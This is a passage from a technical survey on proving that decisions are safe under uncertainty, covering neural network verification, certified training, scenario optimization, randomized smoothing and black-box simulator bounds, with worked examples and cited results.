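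Their main test uses a car that must brake for a stationary obstacle. They divided the possible starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and tried to prove each cell safe or find a collision starting from it. Cai, Fan and Bak (2025) had left 38% of the cells unresolved for a grayscale version of the problem.

| Image generator | Verifier | Proved safe | Collision found | Unresolved | GPU-hours |
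|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grayscale adversarial network | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Grayscale adversarial network | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour world model | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

Most of the new proofs in the grayscale problem, 2,208 of 3,867, came from forward analysis, which encloses the states reachable from each cell step by step. Backward analysis starts from the collision states and encloses all earlier states that could lead to them. If the forward enclosure at some intermediate step doesn't overlap with the backward one, no collision can follow. Neither enclosure has to cover the whole journey, so both can be tighter. Backward analysis proved another 3,774 cells safe, but Cai and colleagues had already proved 2,669 of these. In the colour problem, nearly all of the unresolved cells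 were ones that Akinwande and colleagues hadn't yet analysed, and they estimate that finishing would take about 3,600 GPU-hours in total.

Most of the collisions are unavoidable. At full braking, the modelled car slows by 7.93 m/s each second and needs about 25 metres to stop from 20 m/s. By this calculation, no controller could stop the car in time from about 32% of the starting states.

The controller contains a network that estimates the distance from the image, and a more accurate version of this network was harder to verify. With a simple convolutional network, the average distance error was 0.38 metres, and the verifier proved 120 cells safe in about 10 GPU-hours. With a larger network that uses attention, the error fell to 0.17 metres, but the verifier proved only 10 cells safe.

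The colour generator has 29,000 parameters and produces images of 32 by 32 pixels. It reproduced unseen frames better than an adversarial network 130 times its size, but both the training and test frames came from a driving simulator. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects the generator to a real camera. A small average error on test frames doesn't provide one, because the controller might react badly to a detail that the generator never produces.

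### Training models to have tight bounds

Engineers can make verification easier by including the size of the bounds in the training objective, a method called certified training. For example, the robot navigation benchmark at ARCH-COMP has two controllers, one trained on individual states and the other on whole sets of states. CORA verified the second about 180 times as fast as the first.

Shen and Chou train their world models to minimize

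prediction error + λ log(1 + total width of the enclosures over all steps),

where λ sets the weight of the second term. They begin with one-step predictions and gradually lengthen the horizon, while reducing the starting uncertainty from a large value to the intended one. In their tests, this made the enclosures much tighter and the predictions only slightly less accurate.

The penalty carries a risk when it is used to train world models that it does not carry for controllers. If a controller makes the enclosures smaller, the system's behaviour in the model is more predictable. A world model can also shrink the enclosures by wrongly predicting that errors die out. Suppose the real system doubles any error at each step, but the penalty leads the model to learn a factor of 1.8. An initial error of 0.1 grows to 3.2 after five steps in the real system, but the model predicts 1.9. The certificate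 would then be correct for the model but too optimistic about the real system. Shen and Chou partly address this by comparing the enclosures with samples from the true dynamics. The enclosures matched these samples more closely after certified training. This comparison requires access to the true dynamics for testing.

Researchers have often got better certified results by training with loose interval bounds than with tighter relaxations, even though tighter relaxations are closer to the true worst case and so should give a better training objective. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2022) found that tighter relaxations can be harder to optimize, because the bound may jump as the weights change or react too strongly to small changes in them.

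The running example contains such a jump. CROWN's standard rule sets the slope α of the third neuron's lower line to 1 when z ranges from −1 to 1, which gives a bound of 2.3 at x = 0.3. Replacing ReLU(z) with ReLU(z − 0.001) hardly changes the network, but it changes α to 0 and lowers the bound to about 1.3. A gradient method can't detect this drop from the slope of the bound on either side. The interval bound is looser, at 2.5 in both cases, but it changes smoothly enough for training to make steady progress.

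Later work suggests that the problem lies in the optimization rather than in tight bounds themselves. In *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024), Balauca, Müller and colleagues average the training objective over small random changes to the weights, which smooths out its jumps. Tight relaxations then outperformed the leading methods in many tests on the same architectures. However, each training step may need many bound calculations, and for a world model each calculation would cover a whole sequence of predictions.

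*Certified Training: Small Boxes Are All You Need* (Müller, Eckert and colleagues, 2022) uses adversarial search to find a harmful input, then propagates intervals over a small box around it rather than over the full uncertainty set. The smaller box puts less pressure on the network to be insensitive to its inputs, which usually preserves more accuracy. But the training objective is no longer an upper bound on the worst case, so the finished network needs a separate proof over the full set.

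## Sampling the uncertainty and what it guarantees

Bound propagation and branch-and-bound need the network's weights or the simulator's equations, and their bounds may become too loose to use over long plans. Random sampling only requires running the model, but it gives a weaker guarantee, that few values of z break the constraint rather than that none do.

### The scenario program

The planner draws N values of z independently from a probability distribution over Z, then solves

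minimize cost(x) subject to f(x, zᵢ) ≤ c for i = 1, …, N.

This is a scenario program, and its solution x_N depends on the draw. The violation probability V(x) is the probability that a new z from the same distribution breaks the constraint at x. Calafiore and Campi (2005), in *Uncertain Convex Programs*, showed that V(x_N) is small for large enough N if the problem is convex in x. Campi and Garatti (2007), in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Robust Convex Programs*, sharpened the result. Let x have d components. If

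sum over i = 0, …, d − 1 of C(N, i) εⁱ(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i samples from N, then V(x_N) ≤ ε with probability at least 1 − β. The sum is the probability that an event of probability ε happens fewer than d times in N independent trials. No smaller sum would work for every convex problem, because the result is exact whenever d samples always determine the solution.

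The violation probability is the chance that the next z violates the constraints, while β is the chance that the samples already drawn were unrepresentative.

Assif P. K., Chatterjee and Banavar (2019), in *Scenario Approach for Minmax Optimization with Emphasis on the Nonconvex Case*, quote a simpler condition that is sufficient:

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d).

For d = 10, ε = 0.05 and β = 10⁻⁶, this gives 953 samples. A tighter formula in You, Tempo and Xie (2016), *Distributed Algorithms for Robust Convex Optimization via the Scenario Approach*, gives 722, and solving the original condition numerically gives 643. Since N grows only with the logarithm of 1/β, the planner can make β negligible with few extra samples, but halving ε doubles N.

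The three-neuron example has one decision variable and is convex in x, so the theorem applies with d = 1 and the sum reduces to (1 − ε)ᴺ. With 1,375 uniform samples, the planner can be 99.9999% confident that at most 1% of the interval breaks the limit.

### Why the decision must enter convexly

The theorem puts almost no restriction on how z enters f. You et al. require only measurability, a technical condition that makes the violation probability well defined. The guarantee therefore still holds when a neural network maps z to the coefficients of a linear constraint on x, even though duality would fail if the planner treated z as the unknown.

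Convexity in x limits how many samples can influence the solution. A sample is a support constraint if removing it would change the solution. A convex program with d variables has at most d support constraints. With two variables, for example, the solution is typically at a corner where two constraints meet, and moving the other constraints slightly does not change it.

Garatti and Campi (2024), in *Non-convex scenario optimization*, give an example of what goes wrong without convexity. Each sample is an upside-down V, and the planner looks for the lowest point that lies on or above all of them. The solution is at the bottom of a notch between two Vs. Removing a distant V can open a deeper notch where it was, so samples that don't touch the solution may also help determine it. In 500 trials with 400 samples each, the solution depended on between one and nine samples, although the problem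 had only two decision variables.

A neural world model that takes x as an input is usually not convex in x. When it is not convex, the theorem gives no guarantee for any N.

### Counting the samples that determine the decision

*A general scenario theory for non-convex optimization and decision making* (Campi, Garatti and Ramponi, 2018) removes the need for convexity by judging the decision after it is computed. The planner looks for a subset of k samples that alone would have led to the same decision, and the guarantee is stronger when k is smaller.

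The proof treats the remaining samples as a test:

1. Suppose the first k samples fix the decision. The other N − k are then independent of it.
2. If the decision's violation probability exceeds ε, it satisfies all N − k of them with probability at most (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ᵏ.
3. The planner doesn't know beforehand which k samples will matter, so the proof adds up this probability over all C(N, k) possible subsets.
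4. It also adds up over every possible k, allowing a different ε(k) for each, and requires the total to be β.

Dividing β evenly among the N possible values of k gives

ε(k) = 1 − [β / (N · C(N, k))]^(1/(N − k)).

Garatti and Campi later obtained a tighter bound. It requires that the decision stay the same when the planner adds samples the decision already satisfies, and change when the planner adds a sample the decision violates. An exact optimizer with a fixed rule for breaking ties meets both conditions. The table compares the two bounds for N = 1,000 and β = 10⁻⁶.

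| Samples that determine the decision | Bound on the violation probability, 2018 | Bound on the violation probability, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.9% | 2.5% |
| 6 | 5.4% | 3.1% |
| 11 | 7.7% | 4.0% |

Campi and colleagues tested the 2018 bound on a system that a controller must bring close to a target in eight steps, using whole-number inputs from −5 to 5. They drew 1,000 versions of the system, and three of them determined the best inputs. An earlier theory relied on a limit on this number set in advance, but that limit was 511, too high for a useful guarantee. In 100 repetitions, the number stayed between three and seven, and the 2018 bound held every time.

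The main practical difficulty is finding a small subset. The standard method removes samples one at a time and solves the problem again after each removal, so 1,000 samples require about 1,000 further optimizations. With a neural network in the constraints, even one optimization may be slow.

The cutting-set method from earlier can avoid this work. Suppose the planner applies it to the N samples, always adds the sample with the largest violation, and uses a deterministic solver for x. Starting with only the samples in the final list S would produce the same sequence of decisions, so S is a valid subset. If the loop stops with 11 of 1,000 samples in S, the 2018 bound gives 7.7%. This bound holds even if the solver finds only local optima, provided that the final decision satisfies all N samples. The 2024 bound may not apply with a local solver, because a new sample could redirect the solver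 at an early step even if the original final decision already satisfied that sample.

The planner can't choose N in advance to reach a target ε, because k is unknown until the problem is solved. Even a known limit on k doesn't make the convex theorem apply. Garatti and Campi construct a problem where at most two samples determine the solution. With N = 2, half of all draws give a solution whose violation probability is 1, whereas the convex formula with d = 2 would allow a violation probability above 0.9 in at most 19% of draws.

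The theory also assumes that some decision satisfies the constraints for every sample. *Data-Driven Scenario Optimization for Automated Controller Tuning with Probabilistic Performance Guarantees* (2020) softens the constraints to ensure this.

### When the uncertainty is only added on

*Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints* (Gallo, Zoggia and colleagues, 2026) avoids these difficulties for constraints of the form g(x) ≤ b(z), where g can be any function. For each such constraint, only the sample with the smallest b matters. A decision that satisfies the constraint for that sample can fail on a new z only if b(z) is even smaller. The guarantee therefore covers every feasible decision, including suboptimal ones, and the planner can calculate it without solving the optimization problem. With q constraints, the convex theorem applies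 with d = q, however complicated g is.

Suppose a neural network g predicts harm from x alone, and the planner has 1,375 independent measurements of how far the true harm exceeded the prediction. If the planner subtracts the largest of these errors from the limit c, a new error has at most a 1% probability of breaking the constraint, again with 99.9999% confidence.

This argument requires the distribution of errors to be the same for every x. A network is often less accurate far from its training data, and optimization may push x there. Errors measured at typical decisions would then understate the error at the chosen decision.

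Gallo and colleagues tested their method on scheduling power stations, using electricity demand data from Spain. They report that its guarantees were only slightly more conservative than those of the general non-convex theory and took much less time to compute.

### Testing on fresh samples

The simplest remedy is to choose x by any method, then test it on new samples. If V(x) were greater than ε, all N new samples would satisfy the constraint with probability less than (1 − ε)ᴺ. Requiring this to be at most β gives

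N ≥ ln(1/β) / (−ln(1 − ε)).

For ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁶, the planner needs 1,375 runs without a violation. The number doesn't depend on how many components x or z has, or on the shape of f. A planner who decides in advance to tolerate one violation needs 1,661 runs.

This test is meaningless on the samples used to choose the decision, because the planner chose a decision that satisfies them. Campi and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the decision is a list of permitted symbols, and the planner picks the shortest list containing every symbol in the sample. The list passes on all N samples by construction. But if the symbols come from a continuous range, a new one will almost certainly not be on the list, so the violation probability is 1 however large N is. The 2018 theory correctly gives a bound of ε(N) = 1 here, because all N samples are needed to determine the list.

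In less extreme cases, reused samples still contain some information. The non-convex bounds use it by counting only the N − k samples that didn't determine the decision and adding a correction for the choice of subset.

A planner can test several candidates on the same fresh samples if they fix the candidates beforehand and divide β among them. For 1,000 candidates, this raises the number of samples only from 1,375 to 2,062. If the planner revises x after seeing the results, they need another fresh set to test the new decision. They also have to divide β among repeated attempts, since each test has a small chance of passing a bad decision.

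Testing and scenario programs work well together. *On Repetitive Scenario Design* describes a method that alternates between solving a small scenario program and testing the result. Each round needs fewer samples, but the method may take several rounds. Adversarial search can find rare failures faster than random testing, but the points it visits are not independent draws from the distribution, so they don't count towards N.

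### Rare violations can be severe

A bound on V(x) limits how often the harm exceeds c, but not by how much. In the running example at x = 0.8, the harm exceeds c when z is above 0.867, which is 6.7% of the interval. A planner who draws 45 uniform samples has a 4.5% chance of drawing none from this region, in which case the planner accepts x = 0.8 or something stronger.

| x | Share of the interval that breaks the limit | Worst-case harm |
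|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0% | 1.8 |
| 0.715 | 1% | 1.86 |
| 0.75 | 3.3% | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 6.7% | 2.2 |

If violations are allowed on 1% of the interval, x can be 0.715, where the worst-case harm is only slightly above the limit. The excess is small because this network's slopes are gentle. The three-neuron spike from the section on cutting sets could occupy 0.01% of the interval and raise the harm there by any amount. It would change V(x) by at most 0.0001, and there is an 87% chance that 1,375 uniform samples would all miss it.

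If z is drawn anew each time the planner acts, the chance of breaking the limit at least once grows with the number of uses. A decision with V(x) = 1% has a 63% chance of breaking it at least once in 100 uses.

### How far off the sampled optimum can be

Assif P. K. and colleagues consider a planner who wants to minimize the worst-case harm itself. Sampling, like adversarial search, can underestimate this harm but never overestimate it, so the sampled optimum y_N never exceeds the true optimum y*.

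They measured this error for the harm xr − r², where the decision x lies between 0 and 1 and r is the largest absolute value among n unknowns, each between −1 and 1. For a given x, the harm is greatest at r = x/2, where it equals x²/4. The best decision is therefore x = 0, and the true optimum, the worst-case harm at that decision, is 0.

With a million uniform samples, the average error over 25 trials was about 0.25 for 20 unknowns and about 0.5 for 50. These errors are 20% and 40% of the harm's range, because the harm, xr − r², never exceeds 0.25 on these sets. The paper compares them with a range of −1 to 1, which gives 12.5% and 25%.

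This happens because the harm at x = 0 is −r², so a sample reveals the worst case only if all the unknowns are close to zero. With 20 unknowns, r is below 0.5 with probability 0.5²⁰, about one in a million. The smallest r among a million samples is therefore around 0.5, and the planner reports an optimum near −0.25. When the unknowns followed an unbounded normal distribution, the errors rose to 0.45 and 1.3.

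This harm is convex in x, so the scenario theorem applies. With x and the reported optimum as the two decision variables, the theorem guarantees with 99.9999% confidence that fewer than 2 in 100,000 values of z do more harm than reported. The guarantee is correct, but the reported worst case is still wrong by a fifth of the range.

### A bound on the error

Assif P. K. and colleagues also bound the probability that the sampled optimum is too low by η or more, without assuming convexity in x. The bound depends mainly on

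p*(η) = the smallest value, over all x, of the probability that f(x, z) > y* − η.

No decision has a worst-case harm below y*, so every decision has some values of z at which the harm exceeds y* − η. If these values are rare for even one decision, the samples may miss them all, and the sampled worst case for that decision will be lower than any decision can guarantee.

The argument has three steps:

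1. Choose a finite list of K decisions such that, for every x, one of them has nearly the same harm as x, within η/4, at every z. The smallest possible K is called the covering number.
2. If the sampled optimum is too low by η, some decision on the list must have a harm of at most y* − η/4 on every sample.
3. For one decision this has probability at most exp(−N p*(η/4)), so for the whole list it is at most K exp(−N p*(η/4)).

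To keep this probability below β, the planner needs

N ≥ (ln(1/β) + ln K) / p*(η/4).

N grows only with the logarithm of the covering number but is inversely proportional to p*, so rare bad cases are usually the greater obstacle. In the experiment with 20 unknowns and η = 0.25, eight decisions are enough for the list, while p*(η/4) is 0.25²⁰, or about 9 × 10⁻¹³. For β = 10⁻⁶, the formula requires about 17 trillion samples. This number is very cautious, mainly because the proof replaces η with η/4, but even catching only the decision x = 0 with the same confidence would require about 14 million samples.

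For a neural world model, p* is usually unknown because it depends on y* and on how much of Z causes nearly the most harm. *Performance Bounds for the Scenario Approach* (Mohajerin Esfahani, Sutter and Lygeros, 2015) also relates the sampled optimum to the robust optimum for convex problems, but a planner again needs to know how much worse the harm can get on a set of small probability. The planner can work this out from a limit on how fast f changes.

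If p*(η) is zero, no number of samples helps. Assif P. K. and colleagues give an example in which x can be any real number and harmful values of z become ever rarer as x decreases. For any sample, the planner can decrease x until none of the sampled values is harmful, so the error never shrinks. This can't happen if the set of decisions is closed and bounded, f meets a mild continuity condition, and the sampling distribution gives every region of Z some probability.

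### Opponents and shifted distributions

These guarantees are often called distribution-free because they hold for any distribution, even one the planner doesn't know. However, future values of z must come from the same distribution as the samples. If the planner knows only the set Z and samples it uniformly, V(x) is the fraction of Z where x fails. That fraction may have little to do with how often failures occur in practice.

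V(x) is irrelevant when an opponent chooses z after seeing x. At x = 0.715, the opponent would choose z = 1 every time and cause a harm of 1.86. With a spike in the network, they could cause far more harm, so the planner needs a bound on the worst case.

A shift in the distribution does limited harm if no set of z values becomes more than κ times as likely as before, because V(x) then grows by at most a factor of κ. Suppose the planner sampled z from the whole interval from −1 to 1, but in practice z is uniform between 0.8 and 1. Then κ is 10, and the violation probability at x = 0.715 rises from 1% to 10%. A planner who expected this shift could aim for 0.1% from the start, which would take about ten times as many samples. *On Learning for Ambiguous Chance Constrained Problems* (2024) studies a related approach that treats the distribution itself as uncertain and limits the violation probability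 for every distribution in a set.

The decision can also cause the shift. If z describes how people respond to a plan, data collected before the plan record their responses to earlier conditions. A simulator can draw new responses for each x, but the samples then depend on x, so the standard theorem no longer applies directly. Testing the final x on fresh samples is still valid within the model.

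### Randomized smoothing

Sampling can also prove a statement about every z near a given point, if the planner first replaces the model with an average. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) established the standard version of this method, randomized smoothing. It makes many copies of an image, adds normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ to each, runs a classifier on the noisy copies, and returns the most common answer.

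For a world model with x fixed, let s(z) be the probability that f(x, z + noise) ≤ c. The smoothed model calls z safe if s(z) is above ½. Moving z shifts the whole noise distribution, and a small shift can't change any probability by much. If s(z₀) ≥ p for some p above ½, the smoothed model gives the answer "safe" for every z closer to z₀ than

σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. The planner estimates p from random noise and uses a lower confidence limit, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. It works for a network of any size or architecture, because it requires only the network's answers.

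The certificate applies to the smoothed model, which can differ from the original. Suppose f exceeds the limit only for z between 0.40 and 0.42, and the noise has σ = 0.2. At z = 0.41, the noisy input falls in that range about 4% of the time, so s(z) is 96%. The certified distance is 0.2 × 1.75 = 0.35, so the smoothed model correctly receives a certificate for all z between 0.06 and 0.76, even though the original model predicts a violation at 0.41.

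This is acceptable for an image classifier, a controller or a safety monitor, because engineers can deploy the smoothed version. But a world model is supposed to describe what will happen, and the harm in the real system isn't an average over artificial noise. The planner would need a separate reason to believe that the smoothed model is accurate.

The method works on much larger image networks than exact verifiers can usually handle. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy on ImageNet, a large photo dataset, against any image change of length up to 0.5 (the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes). In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues raised this to 71% by using a pretrained diffusion model to remove the noise before classification.

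Certification still takes a lot of computation. Cohen and colleagues' main experiments used 100,000 noisy copies per image. The guarantee is also weak when every unknown can change at once. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, and if they all change equally, a perturbation with a total length of 0.5 changes each by only about a third of a brightness level out of 255.

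## Simulators that can only be run

Random testing can miss rare violations. Proving that a decision holds for every z is harder when the simulator is a black box, which the planner can run but not look inside.

### Why runs alone prove nothing

Like the local searches in the cutting-set method, a finite number of simulator runs can miss a harmful spike between the tested points. A procedure that accepts a decision after N harmless runs would also accept it if there were such a spike. So a procedure that never accepts an unsafe decision can't accept any decision at all.

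Choosing the points at random doesn't help much. Suppose Z is divided into a million equal intervals and the procedure runs the simulator 1,000 times. The runs fall in at most 1,000 of the intervals, so there is some interval that the procedure has at least a 99.9% chance of missing, and the harmful spike could be there. This argument doesn't apply to probability guarantees, but only because they allow failures on such a small part of Z.

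To cover all of Z, the planner has to assume something about the harm between the runs.

### A limit on how fast the harm changes

The simplest assumption is that f is Lipschitz in z, which means that for some constant L,

|f(x, z) − f(x, z′)| ≤ L‖z − z′‖ for all z and z′ in Z.

One run at z then bounds the harm everywhere within a distance r of it by f(x, z) + Lr.

In the running example, the slope in z is never steeper than 3, so L = 3. At x = 0.675 the worst case is 1.7, which is 0.1 below the limit of 1.8. Suppose the planner divides the interval from −1 to 1 into 30 equal parts and runs the model at the midpoint of each. Every z is within 1/30 of a run, so the harm can exceed the nearest result by at most 3/30 = 0.1. No result can be higher than 1.7, so the bound cannot exceed 1.8 and 30 runs are certain to be enough. The highest result is 1.642, which gives a bound of 1.742.

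The slack is essential because at x = 0.7, where there is none, any L above 3 keeps the bound above 1.8 however many runs the planner makes. Stopping at 0.675 sacrifices little here, but the number of runs grows quickly with the number of unknowns. With ten unknowns and the same constant (measuring distance by the largest change in any one unknown), the planner needs 30 parts in each of ten directions, or about 6 × 10¹⁴ runs, which would take 19 million years at one second per run.

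An adaptive method can avoid many of these runs. *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates* (Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz, 2021) analyses a form of branch and bound. The method runs the program at the centre of each part, adds L times the part's radius to get an upper bound, and splits the part with the highest bound. At x = 0.675 in the example, halving only the parts whose bound exceeds 1.8 settles the question in 11 runs.

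Bachoc and colleagues prove that the number of runs needed to find the maximum and certify it to within ε is roughly proportional to

∫ dz / (φ(x) − f(x, z) + ε)ᵈ,

where the integral covers Z and d is the number of unknowns. They also prove that no certified method can do much better. Regions where the harm is far below its maximum add little to the integral, so the savings are large if most of Z is harmless by a wide margin. A constant function is the worst case. Any single run finds its maximum, but ruling out a hidden bump takes about (L/ε)ᵈ runs, as many as a plain grid.

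### Where the constant comes from

All of this requires a value of L at least as large as the true one. Bachoc and colleagues assume the planner has such a value, though they note that the exact constant is rarely known for a black box. Their results also suggest that no certified method can adapt to an unknown L.

The steepest slope between tested points is only a lower bound on L, so an estimate of L taken from the runs can be too low. Suppose the planner in the example runs the model at x = 0.8 for z = −0.5, 0 and 0.5. The harms are 1.3, 0.8 and 1.0, and the steepest slope between them is 1. If L were 1, the harm could not exceed 1.3 + 0.5 = 1.8 anywhere, and x = 0.8 would pass. The true worst case is 2.2. Doubling the estimate would have prevented this mistake, but any fixed multiple would be too small for some steeper function. A certificate based on an estimated L therefore depends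 on the estimate being high enough. Further runs can show that it is too low, but they can't confirm that it is high enough.

Physical knowledge sometimes gives a valid constant L. If z is the delay before a car travelling at 20 m/s starts to brake, each extra second adds 20 metres to the stopping distance, so L is 20 metres per second of delay.

Contact with an obstacle breaks the assumption even for this car. Suppose the harm is the speed at impact, and the brakes slow the car by 8 m/s each second. A car that would have needed one more centimetre to stop hits the obstacle at 0.4 m/s. An extra delay of 0.0005 seconds is enough to use up that centimetre, so the harm rises at an average rate of 800 m/s per second of delay. Over the first tenth of a millimetre the average rate is 8,000, and it grows without limit as the distance shrinks towards zero.

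Thresholds and discrete events can make the output jump. For example, a relay disconnects a power line when the current passes a set value, or a small delay changes which of two vehicles enters a junction first. If the harm jumps by 0.5, the slope between two runs 0.001 apart on either side of the jump is 500, and it is steeper for closer runs. A planner who knows where the jumps are can split Z there and use a separate constant for each part, but an unknown jump is as hard to rule out as a spike.

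Even a smooth simulator may have a Lipschitz constant too large to be useful. If each time step can double a small difference in the state, 20 steps can multiply it by about a million.

### Confidence bounds from a Gaussian process

A Gaussian process makes a more detailed assumption and can need far fewer runs. It is a probability distribution over functions, and its kernel sets how closely the outputs at two inputs are related. A common kernel is the squared exponential, exp(−d²/2l²), where d is the distance between the inputs and l is a length scale. Given some runs, standard formulas produce a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for the harm at every untested input. If σ is 1 everywhere at the start, a single noise-free run reduces it to 0.10 at a distance of l/10, but only to 0.80 at a distance of l. The planner uses μ − √β σ and μ + √β σ as lower and upper confidence bounds, where β controls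 their width.

Bogunovic, Jegelka and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, use these bounds in an algorithm called StableOpt. They maximize a reward that an adversary tries to lower. With the signs reversed for a harm, each round has three steps:

1. Choose the decision xₜ whose worst case looks best according to the lower bounds, by minimizing over x the largest lower bound over Z.
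2. For this decision, choose the zₜ in Z with the highest upper bound.
3. Run the simulator at (xₜ, zₜ) and update the Gaussian process.

After T rounds, the algorithm returns the candidate whose highest upper bound over Z was lowest.

Choosing x optimistically and z pessimistically limits how much worse xₜ can be than the best decision. Suppose the confidence bounds are correct everywhere. Since xₜ maximizes the worst-case upper bound, the best achievable worst case is at most the upper bound at (xₜ, zₜ). Since zₜ minimizes the lower bound for xₜ, the true worst case of xₜ is at least the lower bound at (xₜ, zₜ). The decision xₜ is therefore worse than the best one by at most the distance between the two bounds at that point, 2√β σ. The next run is at this point, so each round either finds a nearly optimal decision or removes a lot of uncertainty.

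Bogunovic and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − ξ, the returned decision's worst case is within η of the best achievable one once

T / (β_T γ_T) ≥ C/η².

Here γ_T is the most information that T runs could give about the function, and C depends on the noise in the results. With the squared exponential kernel and p inputs, counting both x and z, the required T grows roughly as (1/η²)(log(1/η))²ᵖ. This avoids the factor of (1/η)ᵖ that a grid would need, because functions typical of this kernel are too smooth to contain narrow spikes.

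The Matérn kernel allows rougher functions and has a parameter ν that sets their smoothness. Bogunovic and colleagues prove that with this kernel, when the adversary shifts the design itself, any algorithm needs a number of runs at least proportional to (1/η)^(2 + p/ν). With p = 10 and ν = 2.5, halving η multiplies this minimum by 64. Their proof uses functions with narrow regions of bad outcomes that take many runs to find.

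The guarantee requires the planner to know the kernel and a limit B on the function's norm, which is large for functions that vary widely or abruptly. A narrow spike has a very large norm, so B excludes it much as L does. Running the simulator can't establish B either.

The experiments departed from these conditions. Bogunovic and colleagues used √β = 2 throughout because they considered the theoretical β too conservative, and they estimated the kernel's parameters from data. In one test, the reward was a polynomial in two variables, and the adversary could shift the design by up to 0.5. The design with the highest reward, 20.82, had a worst-case reward of −22.34, while the most robust design had a worst-case reward of −4.33. Over 100 repetitions of 100 rounds, StableOpt did much better than the alternatives, which ended up near the design with the highest reward. But Bogunovic and colleagues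 had first used 500 points with known rewards to set the kernel's parameters, five times the number of rounds in each repetition.

In a second test, a robot pushed an object towards one of two possible targets. StableOpt again beat the alternatives, except in some of the earliest rounds. These results support using it to find robust decisions with few runs, but they don't test whether its upper bounds are reliable enough for a certificate.

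Such a certificate would also require finding the global maximum of the upper confidence bound over Z. The planner can evaluate this bound without running the simulator again, but the bound may have many local maxima. For continuous problems, Bogunovic and colleagues suggest an approximate local search, which can miss the global one.

### Outer approximation without derivatives

Derivative-free outer approximation adapts the cutting-set method to simulators that provide no gradients. It keeps a finite list S of harmful z values and repeats three steps:

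1. Near the current x, fit a simple model to the simulator's results for the values in S, and use it to find a decision with a lower maximum harm over S. The region in which the method trusts the model grows after good predictions and shrinks after bad ones.
2. Run the simulator for the new decision at a finite sample of points in Z, and add the most harmful one to S.
3. Make the sample denser.

The method's convergence theorem assumes that f and its gradient in x are Lipschitz, even though the method never computes the gradient. If the samples eventually fill Z, any point that the decisions keep returning to is stationary. At such a point, some weighted average of the gradients at the worst values of z is zero, so no small step in x reduces φ at a steady rate. The point may be only a local optimum.

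The theorem describes what happens in the limit. At any finite stage, if every z lies within δ of a sampled point, the sampled worst case can still be too low by up to Lδ. A planner who wants to stop and certify the current decision therefore needs to know L and to sample as densely as the grid above.

Conn and Vicente, in *Bilevel Derivative-Free Optimization and Its Application to Robust Optimization*, had earlier used local models for both the inner and outer problems, and derived conditions under which the inner problem can be solved inexactly. These conditions are meant to ensure convergence. However, Kuchlbauer, Liers and Stingl point out in *Outer Approximation for Mixed-Integer Nonlinear Robust Optimization* that protecting against every z requires a global solution when the inner problem is nonconvex, which a local model of a black box cannot provide.

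### Verifying a network in place of the simulator

The planner can also train a neural network g on the simulator's results and verify g with the exact methods described earlier, lowering the limit from c to c − ε to allow for the network's error. But ε must be at least the maximum of f − g over Z, and the planner can evaluate f − g only by running the simulator, so the spike argument applies to f − g too.

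A Lipschitz constant can again bound the error between runs, but the planner may not need fewer runs. If f and g can each change by 3 per unit of z, their difference can change by up to 6. The 30 runs in the example then leave an allowance of 0.2 between runs, twice as much as when the planner bounds f directly. If the planner somehow knew that the error changes by at most 0.3 per unit, three runs would reduce the allowance to 0.1. The network therefore saves runs only if the planner knows that it matches the simulator's slopes as well as its values. It can still help when there are many decisions to compare, because the planner can check all of them against one network, provided that ε holds for every x as well as every z.

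A case in which ε could be computed exactly shows how much depends on it. The power-station networks of Venzke and colleagues imitate a program that solves a linear optimization problem with known equations. The researchers could therefore put the problem's optimality conditions into the same mixed-integer program as the network and maximize the difference between the network's output and the problem's solution. The table gives the largest error in any generator's output, as a percentage of that generator's range.

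| Grid | Average over test cases | Largest in 100,000 samples | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 buses | 0.06% | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| 30 buses | 0.03% | 2.0% | 6.4% |
| 39 buses | 0.30% | 6.2% | 64.4% |
| 57 buses | 0.03% | 0.5% | 18.6% |
| 118 buses | 3.35% | 35.0% | 265.7% |

A planner who set ε from the samples for the 57-bus grid would have allowed for an error of 0.5% when the network could be wrong by 18.6%. An exact proof about the network would not have revealed the mistake. On two larger grids, with 162 and 300 buses, the solver did not finish within three hours, even with the equations available.

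Recent work on control uses both smoothness assumptions and sampling to bound this error. In *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026) train a neural network to imitate and replace a program that solves an optimization problem at every time step. They fix ε first, then use Lipschitz constants for the program and the network to calculate how densely the training data must cover the possible states. *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks* (2025) also trains the network to a chosen error bound instead of checking the error afterwards. The resulting guarantee is deterministic, but according to Alsmeier and colleagues, engineers can apply the procedure only "once Lipschitz bounds are specified".

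They treat the network's error as a disturbance and tighten the safety limits to absorb it. If one step of the system multiplies differences in the state by at most a, and an error in the action changes the next state by at most b times its size, the margin needed after n steps is

bε(aⁿ − 1)/(a − 1).

With ε = 0.01, a = 1.2 and b = 1, this is 0.07 after 5 steps and 1.87 after 20. Alsmeier and colleagues acknowledge that the tightening can grow with the planning horizon until, in extreme cases, no feasible plan remains. They demonstrate the method on a simulated chemical reactor with four state variables.

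*Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues, 2025) also proves error bounds for networks that imitate dynamical systems and treats the error as a disturbance. One of its applications is compressing a large neural network into a smaller one. In that case the large network's weights are known, so the planner does not face a black box.

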